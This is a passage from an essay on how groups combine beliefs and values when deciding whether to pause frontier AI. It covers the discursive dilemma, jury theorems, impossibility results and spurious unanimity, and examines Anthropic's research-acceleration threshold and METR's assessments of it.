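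Even the right forecast doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats this as a normative question, asking how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That alone doesn't show that they think a catastrophe is likely, because someone who puts the probability at 2 per cent may consider even that too high.

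The 10 per cent threshold in the example of the five people depends on the assumption that a catastrophe is 10 times as bad as the delay. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent, and both the average of 20.6 per cent and the logarithmic pool of 6 per cent are high enough to justify a pause. If it is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 25 per cent, and both are too low. The choice between the two pooling rules changes the decision only if a catastrophe is between about 5 and 17 times as bad as the delay.

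## Aggregating facts and values separately or together

A group deciding whether to pause has to settle how large the risk is and how much risk is acceptable. It can vote on these two questions separately and combine the answers, or it can hold a single vote on the pause. The two procedures can lead to opposite decisions even if nobody changes their mind.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three voters agree that a country should pause frontier AI if and only if two claims are true. P is "the chance of catastrophe exceeds 5 per cent" and Q is "a chance above 5 per cent is unacceptable".

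| | P | Q | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majorities contradict each other. The group pauses if it votes on P and Q and draws the conclusion, but not if it votes on the pause directly. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, gives the example of a defendant who is liable only if they did a certain thing and had a contractual obligation not to do it. A majority of the judges can accept each claim even though a majority finds the defendant not liable.

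The conflict can be greater with three premises. Suppose the pause also has to be effective, and Anna, Ben and Carla each reject a different premise. Two of the three then accept each premise, but all three oppose the pause.

The dilemma can also lead a group that votes on each reason separately to reject a pause that most members support. Suppose that either the danger of people losing control of AI or the danger of criminals misusing it would justify a pause. Anna believes only in the first danger, Ben only in the second, and Carla in neither. Two of the three support a pause, but each reason for it loses by two votes to one.

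List calculates that if all four combinations of views on P and Q are equally common, the original dilemma arises about 9 per cent of the time with three voters and 25 per cent in large groups. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit also proved that no voting method that meets a few minimal conditions can always avoid such problems. Roughly speaking, a group that decides each claim only from its members' opinions about that claim will sometimes contradict itself, unless one member decides everything.

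### Which vote is more likely to be right

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz use Condorcet's theorem to compare the two procedures. Suppose that P and Q are both true, so a pause is correct. Each voter has a 0.7 probability of being right about each premise, independently of the other premise. The probability that a voter accepts both is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so on average slightly less than half the electorate votes for the pause. The table gives the probability that the group decides to pause.

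| Number of voters | One vote on the pause | Separate votes on P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 101 | 0.42 | almost 1 |
| 1,001 | 0.26 | almost 1 |

A large electorate would almost certainly accept both premises but would probably reject the pause that follows from them. List proves that when both premises are true, a direct vote becomes reliable in large groups only if competence on each premise is above the square root of 0.5, or about 0.707. With three premises, the threshold is the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.794.

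These results depend heavily on the assumption that a voter's judgments about the two premises are independent. When competence is 0.7, a correlation of only 0.05 between the two judgments raises expected support for the pause to 50 per cent. If everyone who is right about P is also right about Q, 70 per cent of voters will support the pause and the two procedures will agree. The problem persists under stronger correlations when voters are less competent. At a competence of 0.6, expected support is only 36 per cent if the judgments are independent, and a correlation of almost 0.6 would be needed to raise it to 50 per cent.

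A direct vote can do better when at least one premise is false and pausing is therefore wrong. Suppose P is true and Q is false. A voter who gets both premises wrong will reject P, accept Q, and still correctly vote against the pause. Only a voter who is right about P and wrong about Q will vote for it, and the probability of this is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With three voters, the probabilities of a correct decision are as follows.

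| True premises | One vote on the pause | Separate votes on P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Only one | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Neither | 0.98 | 0.95 |

If each premise independently has a 20 per cent chance of being true, the direct vote is right with probability 0.93 and the separate votes with probability 0.90. If each has an 80 per cent chance, these probabilities fall to 0.63 for the direct vote and 0.70 for the separate votes. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that a direct vote tends to be better when there are few voters, they are not very competent, and the premises are unlikely to be true. Separate votes are better in most other cases.

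The advantage of the direct vote comes from mistakes that happen to lead to the right decision. Someone who cares only about the decision can welcome this, but a country that rightly rejects a pause because it wrongly thinks the risk is tiny might also stop monitoring the risk. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that separate votes are always at least as likely to reach the correct decision for the right reasons. Separate votes also make the group's reasons public, so critics can challenge them.

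Hartmann and Sprenger (2011) strengthen this result in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*. They prove that if voters are right about each premise more than half the time, then among rules that treat each premise and its denial alike, separate votes are the best way to get all the answers right. However, these votes can commit a group to a policy that hardly anyone supports. If 51 per cent accept P and 51 per cent accept Q, as few as 2 per cent may accept both. Legislators who had voted for the premises might then refuse to pass the pause, and nobody could force them to be consistent.

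One compromise is to have people vote on whole packages, such as "the risk is above 5 per cent but acceptable, so don't pause", and choose the package with the most votes. In the example where both premises are true, the correct package gets about 49 per cent of the vote and the others get 21, 21 and 9 per cent. A large electorate would therefore choose correctly with this method, although a direct vote on the pause would fail.

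### Separating the factual question from the moral one

One advantage of separate votes is that experts could estimate the risk and the public could decide how much risk to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the better procedure depends partly on which questions voters are competent to answer. Someone who is good at judging policies as a whole may be bad at judging the premises behind them.

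Dividing the question this way assumes that people can answer the factual part without using their values. The argument from inductive risk suggests that someone who dreads a catastrophe may accept P on weaker evidence than someone who dreads delay. That person's values would then influence both votes, although the group thinks it has confined them to the vote on Q.

The wording of the premises can also lead to the wrong result. Suppose all three voters think the risk is 30 per cent and would tolerate up to 10 per cent, so they all want a pause. They all accept P, but they all reject Q because they would tolerate a risk of 7 per cent. Separate votes on P and Q would therefore reject the pause. The mistake is to assume that these voters would support a pause only if they accepted Q.

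The group could avoid this mistake by asking each person for a number. However, the original dilemma can still arise:

| | Estimated risk | Highest acceptable risk | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8% | 4% | Yes |
| Ben | 8% | 10% | No |
| Carla | 3% | 4% | No |
| Median | 8% | 4% | Yes |

It is also unclear what it would mean to be right about Q with probability 0.7. Hartmann and Sprenger treat the premises as matters of fact. Q is a moral claim, so their theorem applies to it only if moral claims have correct answers or something else can supply a standard. Without such a standard, the country could make a well-informed choice about the pause but not a correct one, because the vote on Q would only record what most people are willing to accept. The vote on P could still be a reliable way to find the truth.

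### Agreement for opposite reasons

Yes-or-no votes don't record how confident people are or how much they care. Including this information creates a different problem, which can arise even when everyone supports the same policy.

Suppose a country consists of two equal groups, and AI will lead to one of two outcomes. In outcome X, machines do nearly all the work. In outcome Y, AI remains a tool and most people keep their jobs. The leisure group wants X, the work group wants Y, and each is 90 per cent sure that the outcome it wants will happen. Each group values the outcome it wants at 1, the other outcome at −2 and a pause at 0.

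| | Chance of X | Value of X | Value of Y | Expected value of proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure group | 90% | 1 | −2 | 0.7 |
| Work group | 10% | −2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Averaged beliefs, summed values | 50% | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each group expects to gain 0.7 from proceeding, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. But if we average their beliefs and add up their values, proceeding scores −1 and the country should pause. Pooling the beliefs differently would not change this result, because in either outcome one group gains 1 and the other loses 2, for a total of −1.

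Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The paper describes a poor country that could build a bridge to a rich neighbour at no cost to itself. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and ideas to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect it to add only a little convenience and leave the traditions they value intact. Mongin thinks their unanimous support gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge.

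Mongin argues against the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. He says an outside observer needs reasons for ranking the options, and the mere fact that people prefer something isn't a reason. The observer therefore has to rely on the citizens' own reasons, which conflict in this case. On Mongin's view, the citizens' opinions don't settle whether the bridge is a good or bad idea.

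This may seem disrespectful to the citizens, who all know what they want. Mongin partly allows for this objection by distinguishing the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people. A unanimous vote to develop superintelligence could give a government the authority to go ahead without being good evidence that it should.

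### Why beliefs and values are hard to combine

Someone might hope to find a better formula, which respects unanimous preferences and also gives everyone some influence. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this is impossible under the following conditions:

- The group chooses the option with the highest expected value, as a rational individual would.
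- Its probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on their values.
- If all the members have the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option if everyone prefers another available one.

The only procedures that meet all these conditions take the group's probabilities from a single person, whatever anyone else believes.

The two-group example shows where the conflict comes from. Everyone prefers proceeding, so the country must proceed. But with equal weight on both groups' values, proceeding has a negative score whatever probabilities the country uses. By the leisure group's beliefs, the leisure group can expect to gain 0.7 and the work group can expect to lose 1.7. If the country adopts those beliefs, proceeding has a positive score only when the leisure group's values get more than 71 per cent of the weight. If the leisure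 group expected to gain only 0.07, its values would need 96 per cent.

The problem arises only when people disagree about both beliefs and values. If the members of a group assign the same probabilities, the group can respect their unanimous preferences by maximising a weighted sum of their values, as the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955.

The difficulty remains when people express beliefs as ranges instead of exact probabilities. Economists had earlier shown that a group can follow its members' unanimous preferences and take everyone's tastes into account only if all the members' ranges share at least one probability. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that, under a variant of the Pareto principle, even identical ranges aren't enough. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility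 to people who take some probabilities more seriously than others.

### Following only some unanimous preferences

The best-known repair weakens the Pareto principle. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen who agree to duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. They can't both be right, and Gilboa and colleagues deny that society should approve of the duel just because both men want it.

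They therefore require society to follow unanimous opinion only about options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's values are a weighted sum of individuals' values and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. Society can then give weight to everyone and reject the duel. With equal weights, it would also pause in the example of the leisure and work groups.

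However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. It even allows one person to have all the weight, unless society adds a condition to prevent this.

People can also agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. The two experts in the earlier example both put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, but one expected AI to escape human control and the other expected people to misuse it. The restricted principle counts their shared estimate as agreement. Dietrich (2021) objects in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that this reintroduces spurious unanimity.

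Mongin gives a more surprising example, in which it is a mistake to adopt a probability that people agree on. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white will say 10 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew black will say 90 per cent. If both say 10 per cent, the average of their answers is 10 per cent, but the observer can work out that both drew white, so the right answer is 100 per cent. They would realise this too if they heard each other's answers.

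Dietrich also objects that groups that average their probabilities respond irrationally to new information. He avoids this problem by adding up values as before but pooling beliefs geometrically. He proves that this is the only way for a group to be fully rational, provided it changes its preferences smoothly and respects unanimous preferences at least when everyone has the same beliefs.

The two methods can lead to opposite decisions. In Dietrich's version of the duel, one man is afraid of dying and the other isn't, and both expect to win. At first, the duel scores about −0.75 under both methods, so the men should not fight. They then learn that neither has a better weapon. Both still want to fight, but the duel now scores −0.19 with averaged beliefs, which means they should call it off, and 0.01 with geometric pooling, which means they should go ahead.

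### When everyone's opinions are known

An AI policy decision can also depend on something as minor as the choice of units. Suppose two people are deciding on a ten-year pause. Anna thinks it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and that a catastrophe would be 8 times as bad as the delay. The pause would then prevent an expected loss of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 units, which is less than the 1 unit of harm from the delay, so she opposes it. Ben thinks the pause would cut the risk by only 1 percentage point but that a catastrophe would be 80 times as bad as the delay. He also gets 0.8 and opposes it.

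If the delay counts as a loss of 1 unit for both of them, they count a catastrophe as a loss of 44 units on average. They expect the pause to cut the risk by 5.5 percentage points on average, so it prevents an expected loss of 0.055 × 44 ≈ 2.4 units. This is more than the 1 unit lost to the delay, so the pair should pause, although neither wants to.

Suppose instead that a catastrophe counts as 1 unit for both. The delay is then a loss of 1/8 for Anna and 1/80 for Ben, or about 0.069 on average. The pause prevents an expected loss of only 0.055, so the pair should not pause. Neither person's beliefs or values changed between the two calculations. Changing the units changed how much weight each person received, because Ben's concern about catastrophe counts for much more when the delay is set to 1 unit for both.

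Even with a perfect survey of everyone's beliefs and values, therefore, a government couldn't work out what its country should do without deciding whether to respect unanimous preferences, how to pool beliefs, and how to compare one person's gains and losses with another's. There are good arguments for each of these choices, but people can reasonably reject any of the choices. Economists are still looking for better principles. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), for example, derives rules for groups whose members can't rank every pair of options.

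### Group preferences and independent standards

A defender of jury theorems can reply that these results are all about what a group prefers, and that preferring a policy doesn't make it correct. Suppose a pause really would cut the risk by 3 percentage points, and a catastrophe really would be 50 times as bad as the delay. The pause then prevents an expected loss of 1.5 units and causes a loss of 1, so it is correct even though Anna and Ben both oppose it. On this view, methods of combining opinions are only ways of looking for the correct answer, and we can compare how reliably they find it, as Bovens and Rabinowicz do for separate and direct votes.

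This is a good reply about the facts, because how much a pause would reduce the risk doesn't depend on how anyone averages forecasts. It is also a good reply about values if moral realism is true, or if a society already has settled norms about how bad a catastrophe would be.

It is much less convincing if the correct policy is supposed to be the one that best serves the citizens' own goals. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that there isn't always an independent truth for voters to find, but they point out that people who lose a vote often think the decision was wrong for the group, not just for themselves. When members' goals conflict, though, defining the group's goals requires a way of combining values.

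If the leisure group makes up 51 per cent of the country and machines will in fact do nearly all the work, proceeding is correct by the majority's values but incorrect by the total of everyone's values, as in the earlier example of small gains and large losses. The vote would have a correct answer if the country adopted either standard beforehand, but citizens may disagree about the standard as much as they do about work.

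## Narrower questions with clearer answers

Citizens who can't agree on a standard for judging a pause on frontier AI may still agree on how to judge part of the decision. A government could ask which policy makes a catastrophe less likely, what should trigger a halt, or which policy best avoids the disasters that nearly everyone fears. These questions have clearer answers than "should we pause frontier AI?", but a government that answers them may still not know what to do.

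### Fixing the standard in advance

Suppose a government asks voters which policy would make an AI catastrophe before 2040 less likely, with a catastrophe defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Voters can be right or wrong about this whatever their moral views. Jay (2009) argues in *Keeping Truth Safe From Democracy* that political truths can simply be truths about how to achieve a given aim. One example is whether raising interest rates will affect inflation. Someone who doubts that moral facts exist can accept such truths, although Jay adds that choosing the aim requires difficult value judgments.

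Suppose these are the correct probabilities:

| Policy | Catastrophe before 2040 | Catastrophe before 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 8% | 12% |
| Safety tests | 6% | 9% |
| Ten-year pause | 3% | 10% |
| Closing every data centre | 1% | 2% |

The correct answer to the government's question is to close every data centre, which hardly anyone would want. If the only options are safety tests and the pause, the pause is correct for 2040 but the tests are correct for 2060, because much of the danger returns when the pause ends. Whoever sets the date can therefore determine which of the two is correct.

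A negative answer can be more useful than a positive one. If people support a six-month national pause only because they think it would reduce the risk, learning that it wouldn't gives them all a reason to drop it, however much they value survival. But if voters learned that the pause would cut the risk by 1 percentage point, they might still disagree about whether that is worth the delay.

The government could also ask how each policy would affect wages or deaths from cancer. Each of these questions could have a correct answer, but somebody would still have to weigh the answers against each other.

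Jury theorems are easier to apply to clear questions about means, but experts may be better suited than the public to answer them. That can weaken the case for asking a large electorate. Estlund worries that citizens might not recognise the real experts, or might reasonably suspect them of bias. Jay replies that if citizens can't recognise expertise, they will also have trouble electing competent leaders.

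### Rules with a threshold

A conditional rule requires developers to stop if AI reaches a specified capability or level of risk. People with very different forecasts can support the same rule. One person may think dangerous models are decades away and another may expect them next year, but both could want developers to stop when such models arrive. Unlike the agreement in Mongin's bridge example, theirs isn't spurious, provided that both would still want to stop once the models arrived. They may still disagree about where to put the threshold, because someone who thinks a catastrophe would be worse should want to stop at a lower level of risk.

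Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research that outsiders have examined closely. The company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which the policy sets several conditions.

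| Condition for dramatic acceleration | What Anthropic has to judge |
|---|---|
| The company must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress | How far ahead to look, and how confident to be |
| The doubling must be in "aggregate capabilities" | Which tests to include, and how to combine them |
| Progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help | What would have happened without AI |
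| It must be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research | How likely is plausible, and how large a share is substantial |
| If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely | How future models will affect research |

The policy is more exact about what "double" means. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, more computing power and better algorithms together have the same effect as 9 times as much computing power. At double the rate of progress, a year would have the same effect as 81 times as much, because two normal years give 9 × 9. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded the threshold because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress. The October 2024 version, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, instead measured growth in the effective computing power behind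 the world's most capable model, so the same facts could meet one version of the threshold and not another.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

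That estimate is close to a doubling, but it is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark estimate as 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a range of probabilities, the true figure has roughly a 40 per cent chance of being above 2. A company that acts only when a doubling is more likely than not would therefore wait, while one that acts unless it is 90 per cent sure there has been no doubling would act now.

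The threshold is harder to reach because the rate of progress must also be compared with what it would be without AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the rate has risen from 1 to 2, other causes account for 0.2 of the increase, so the rate without AI would now be 1.2. A rate of 2 is double the old rate but only about 1.7 times the rate without AI. On these figures, Anthropic would need a rate of 2.4 to meet both parts of the condition.

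The company's models from July were also a close case. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered it plausible in the private version that the speed-up exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that these models may plausibly have crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

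Better data could resolve some of this uncertainty, but it can't determine which tests belong in "aggregate capabilities" or how large a "substantial" share is. The question may therefore have no determinate answer close to the threshold, just as some shades are neither definitely red nor definitely not red. But if Anthropic were progressing at five times the old rate and AI were clearly responsible, the answer would be the same under every reasonable interpretation.

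On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned public offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it didn't think its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the filing was a forecast about Anthropic's research as a whole, while the earlier judgment covered only that model.

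There is good reason to act on expectations, because benchmarks measure existing models and can show a speed-up only after it has happened. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and METR couldn't publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models because the company had redacted them.

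The word "expect" also makes the correct answer depend partly on Anthropic's own beliefs. If Anthropic sincerely expects a doubling that never comes, it has still met the condition. The policy also treats the threshold as met if "we determine" that it is. It is more sensible to read this determination as the company's opinion about the pace of research, which METR or anyone else with the data could dispute, because a literal reading would make Anthropic right by definition.

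### What the threshold leads to

Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to do more ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, test its models' goals and behaviour more systematically, and publish reports for outside experts to review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. Anthropic calls those goals public targets, not "hard commitments". It is free to pause, but a voter who knew for certain that it had crossed the threshold would still not know whether it should pause.

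Anthropic made its policy less strict partly because of its rivals. It used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It dropped this promise because if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Any rule written in advance can have this problem. Stopping when the risk reaches 10 per cent may be right if rivals would stop too, but wrong if stopping alone would raise the risk to 12 per cent. A rule could include a condition about rivals, but then someone would have to judge whether they were complying.

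The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting its ban, scientific consensus and public buy-in, and both concern people's opinions. Surveys can measure opinion more easily than METR can measure the pace of research, but someone first has to decide who counts as a scientist and how much agreement is enough. If 75 per cent of all AI researchers thought superintelligence would be safe, but only 40 per cent of safety specialists did, people could reasonably disagree about whether there was a scientific consensus.

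The statement and Anthropic's policy also differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the statement, the ban stays in force if scientists remain divided. If Anthropic can't tell whether it has crossed its threshold, it can continue without the extra precautions, although the words "expect" and "plausible" make that threshold easier to cross. Choosing between these defaults is partly a value judgment, because it depends on whether a needless delay or a missed danger would be worse.

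### Avoiding disasters

People with different moral views can all want to avoid Estlund's "primary bads", even if their reasons differ. Jay's list of these includes war, famine, genocide, epidemics, and economic or political collapse. A utilitarian might want to prevent an epidemic because it would cause suffering, and a Christian because human life is sacred. Discussing Rawls's hope that people with different world views can agree on political principles, Estlund argues that each person can accept a principle as true for their own reasons. Voters could likewise all try to find the AI policy that best prevents epidemics without agreeing on why preventing them matters.

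This standard can rank some policies without any further moral judgment. Suppose these are the chances of three disasters over the next 20 years:

| Policy | People lose control of AI | Major epidemic | Major war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Safety tests | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| Global pause | 2% | 9% | 6% |

Safety tests are better than no new rules, because they make two of the disasters less likely and the third no more likely. The pause makes loss of control less likely than the tests do, but it makes the other two disasters more likely, perhaps because it delays new vaccines and leads countries to use force to impose it. Everyone could agree that all three disasters are terrible and still disagree about whether the pause is better than the tests.

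Counting expected deaths would settle the choice between the pause and the tests. If losing control would kill 8 billion people, the pause prevents 240 million expected deaths compared with the tests, because it lowers that risk by 3 percentage points. If an epidemic or a war would kill 50 million, the pause adds 1.5 million expected deaths, because it raises the risk of an epidemic by 1 point and of a war by 2. By this standard the pause is clearly correct. But someone who thinks it is worse for a government to start a war than to fail to prevent an accident could reject the standard, even though they want to avoid every disaster on the list.

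The list also doesn't determine how much benefit to give up. Suppose a permanent ban on advanced AI would cut the chance of an epidemic by 0.01 percentage points but prevent researchers from finding a cure for cancer. Cancer isn't a primary bad, so the ban would be correct if avoiding primary bads were all that mattered. Few people would accept that conclusion. Adding cancer to the list would help in this case, but as the list grows, more policies will reduce one danger on it while increasing another.

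### AI questions in order of clarity

The questions below are ordered from those with the clearest target to those with no agreed target. A question with a clear target can still be very hard to answer.

| Question | Reason for its place |
|---|---|
| Does this model solve at least 80 of these 100 tasks under these conditions? | Anyone with access to the model can run the test and count the results. |
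| Did its developer use more than 10²⁵ operations to train it? | This is also a matter of counting, once the rules specify which computing counts. |
| Will AI directly kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years? | The terms are fairly precise, and events will settle the answer, though nobody knows it yet. |
| Which of two policies makes such a catastrophe less likely? | There is one agreed aim, but the answer depends partly on what would happen under a policy that nobody adopts. |
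| Has AI doubled Anthropic's rate of progress? | The answer is clear if the rate is far from double. Otherwise it depends on which tests and baseline people choose. |
| Do scientists broadly agree that superintelligence would be safe? | A survey could answer this, but only after someone decides whom to ask and how much agreement is enough. |
| Which policy best avoids primary bads? | The answer is clear if one policy is at least as good on every count and better on one. Otherwise people have to weigh one disaster against another. |
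| Is this model safe enough to release? | The answer depends on how much risk is acceptable, though a law could set a limit. |
| Should governments adopt a particular ten-year pause? | Voters need forecasts and values. The answer is clear only if all permissible values support the same option. |
| How much risk is acceptable in return for faster progress? | People disagree about the standard itself, and better forecasts can't supply one. |

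A government can make some of the later questions clearer by setting a standard. If a law defined "safe enough" as less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing 1,000 deaths in a year, the question of whether a model was safe enough to release would become one about probability. Citizens who thought the limit was too strict or too lax would then be disagreeing about the last question in the table.
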